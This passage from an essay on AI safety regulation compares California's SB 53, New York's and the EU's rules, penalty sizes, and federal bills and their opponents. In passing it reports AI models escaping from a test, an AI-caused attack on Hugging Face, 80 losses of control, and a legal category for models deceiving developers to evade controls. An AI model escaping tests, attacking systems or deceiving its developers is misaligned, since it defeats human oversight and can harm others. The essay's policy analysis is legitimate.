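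This has produced at least two public complaints, both against OpenAI. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The same kind of dispute arose over the voluntary commitments, and making the vague wording legally binding did not settle what it meant.

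The second complaint rests on clearer wording. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers listed in the EU's Code. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It also pointed out that OpenAI had instead used an older framework, which doesn't assess the loss of human control, only weeks after its models had escaped from a test.

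OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but that would be only a partial answer, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their frameworks when they release a model. Anyone can see that the tiers are missing, but only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and no such penalty has become public.

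The two complaints suggest that when a law enforces whatever a company writes, the company is safest writing as little as the law allows. OpenAI is open to the second complaint because its framework is precise, with four categories and three tiers. A legislature can counter this incentive by specifying more of the content itself, for instance by requiring every framework to state how long testing lasts and which results stop a release.

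Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because Anthropic explained the change the same day. SB 53 does prohibit a developer from publishing an impressive framework and then privately ignoring it. This is an improvement on 2023, but a much smaller one than the word "binding" suggests.

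The law's precise definitions can also exclude serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical incident. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it fits neither category. It might fit a third, in which a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception showed that catastrophe had become materially more likely. A company could plausibly argue that the attack, the most notorious AI incident of the year, was not a critical incident under the law.

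This may help explain why the state's complaint lists two much older laws on its front page, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it to pursue breaches of other statutes, including SB 53. General duties like these are less certain than a precise rule, but they can cover harms that the drafters of a precise rule didn't foresee.

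### How much a fine costs

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI forecasting, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. That is about $190,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals a little over five minutes of their combined revenue. If a court counted each of the three OpenAI releases as one violation and imposed the maximum each time, the total would equal about 16 minutes of that revenue.

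The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing it.

The EU's maximum fine grows with the company because it is set at 3% of a year's turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. For the two companies together it would be $3 billion. The alternative maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €50 million could in principle lose 30% of a year's revenue.

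| | Maximum for one violation by a company with $50 billion in annual revenue | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | About 11 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | About 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

The expected fine is smaller than these maximums because a regulator won't prove every breach. Suppose this company would earn an extra $10 million by skipping its last week of tests, and a regulator has a 25% chance of proving the breach. Under SB 53, the expected fine for one violation is at most $250,000, a fortieth of the gain. Under the EU's law, it could be as much as $375 million. Even if the Commission imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be $37.5 million, and the company would do better to finish its tests. At the same odds, California's fine alone would deter this breach only if the gain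 were below $250,000.

Old consumer laws may lead to larger penalties than the new AI laws, because courts can count violations in the thousands. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers who read a misleading statement, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the states sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That settlement probably concerns OpenAI more than SB 53's penalties do.

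Besides fining a company, the Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose as much revenue in 55 days off the European market as it would pay under the largest possible fine, and its customers might not come back. California is asking the court for orders as well as money. An order to keep dangerous tests disconnected from the internet could change OpenAI's conduct more than any sum the state is likely to win.

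Bad publicity may also deter companies, especially one about to sell shares. But companies can get bad publicity for breaking voluntary promises too, so it adds little to the case for law unless legal proceedings reveal facts that would otherwise stay hidden. Legal proceedings have already done so in one respect, if California is right that OpenAI disclosed its 80 losses of control to the attorney general's office.

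### Eleven months of evidence

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. Eleven months is long enough to see whether companies produce the documents a law requires and to find badly drafted clauses, such as the narrow definition of an incident. Several companies did produce the documents, and the Future of Life Institute found that leading developers improved their safety frameworks as the legal deadlines approached.

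SB 53 didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened about seven months after the law took effect. That is weak evidence that binding rules fail, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to isolate their tests. A year without incidents wouldn't be good evidence that the law works either, because serious incidents were already rare before 2026. The law's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of better models, political pressure and the companies' own alarm, which all changed at the same time.

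Researchers might eventually be able to compare developers just above the $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, as King and Lenox compared members and non-members of the chemical industry's programme. But only a handful of companies are near the threshold, and the smaller ones release weaker models. Illinois may provide the best comparison if auditors there record the same facts about every developer each year. Those records would begin in 2028 and would lack a baseline from before the law.

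### The federal bills and their opponents

Congress has considered stronger duties than any state has enacted. On 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have given the government access to frontier models 45 days before their release. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting, as any senator can under this procedure (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner said he would keep trying.

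Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, does not oppose every federal law. He had been negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, drawing on a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests, and nobody had published the bill's text.

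The power to block a release would address the largest gap in the state laws, which is that none of them requires approval before a launch. It also resembles the power to withdraw unsafe systems that Stuart Russell proposed in 2023. But the draft would override state AI laws. Depending on its text, it could replace California's and New York's reporting deadlines with a broad duty whose meaning courts would take years to settle.

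The talks had stalled by the end of September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that the committee could act only after the November election, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

Senator Blumenthal is still arguing the point he made in 2023. He and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, want a vote on their bill to create a federal programme that assesses advanced AI systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system in violation of it. A breach that lasted three months would therefore cost $90 million or more, compared with California's penalty of $1 million per violation.

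Opponents mostly argue that regulation would slow American companies down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and suggested that strong regulation could bankrupt the industry. He also claimed that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

The objection that regulation hurts innovation is stronger against some rules than others. A power to block releases could cost a company months of sales if officials were slow or wrong, and officials may be too cautious because they would be blamed for a disaster. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents costs very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The comparison with China is also weaker than Trump suggests, because China already requires providers of public chatbots to complete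 an assessment and a filing that American providers don't face. Opponents can fairly reply that those rules mostly control what chatbots say and may do little to slow research.

Another objection is that a law may reassure people without protecting them. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised this in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. He pointed out that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. His warning also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because people who hear that California regulates frontier AI may wrongly assume that somebody checks the models before release.

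Companies also object to disclosing information. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 addresses much of this objection by letting companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from what they publish. But this also lets a company hide an embarrassing result, unless someone with the power to see the original checks the redactions.

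The complaint that state laws conflict is partly right. If a released model badly disrupted a power grid and killed someone, its developer might have to report within two days under the EU's Code, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, to different offices and under different definitions. A single federal deadline would be simpler. But a developer could meet all three deadlines by preparing one report within two days, and companies this large already employ people to handle such differences in tax and privacy law. These conflicts are a good reason for Congress to write one clear rule, but they do much less to justify canceling the states' rules before then.
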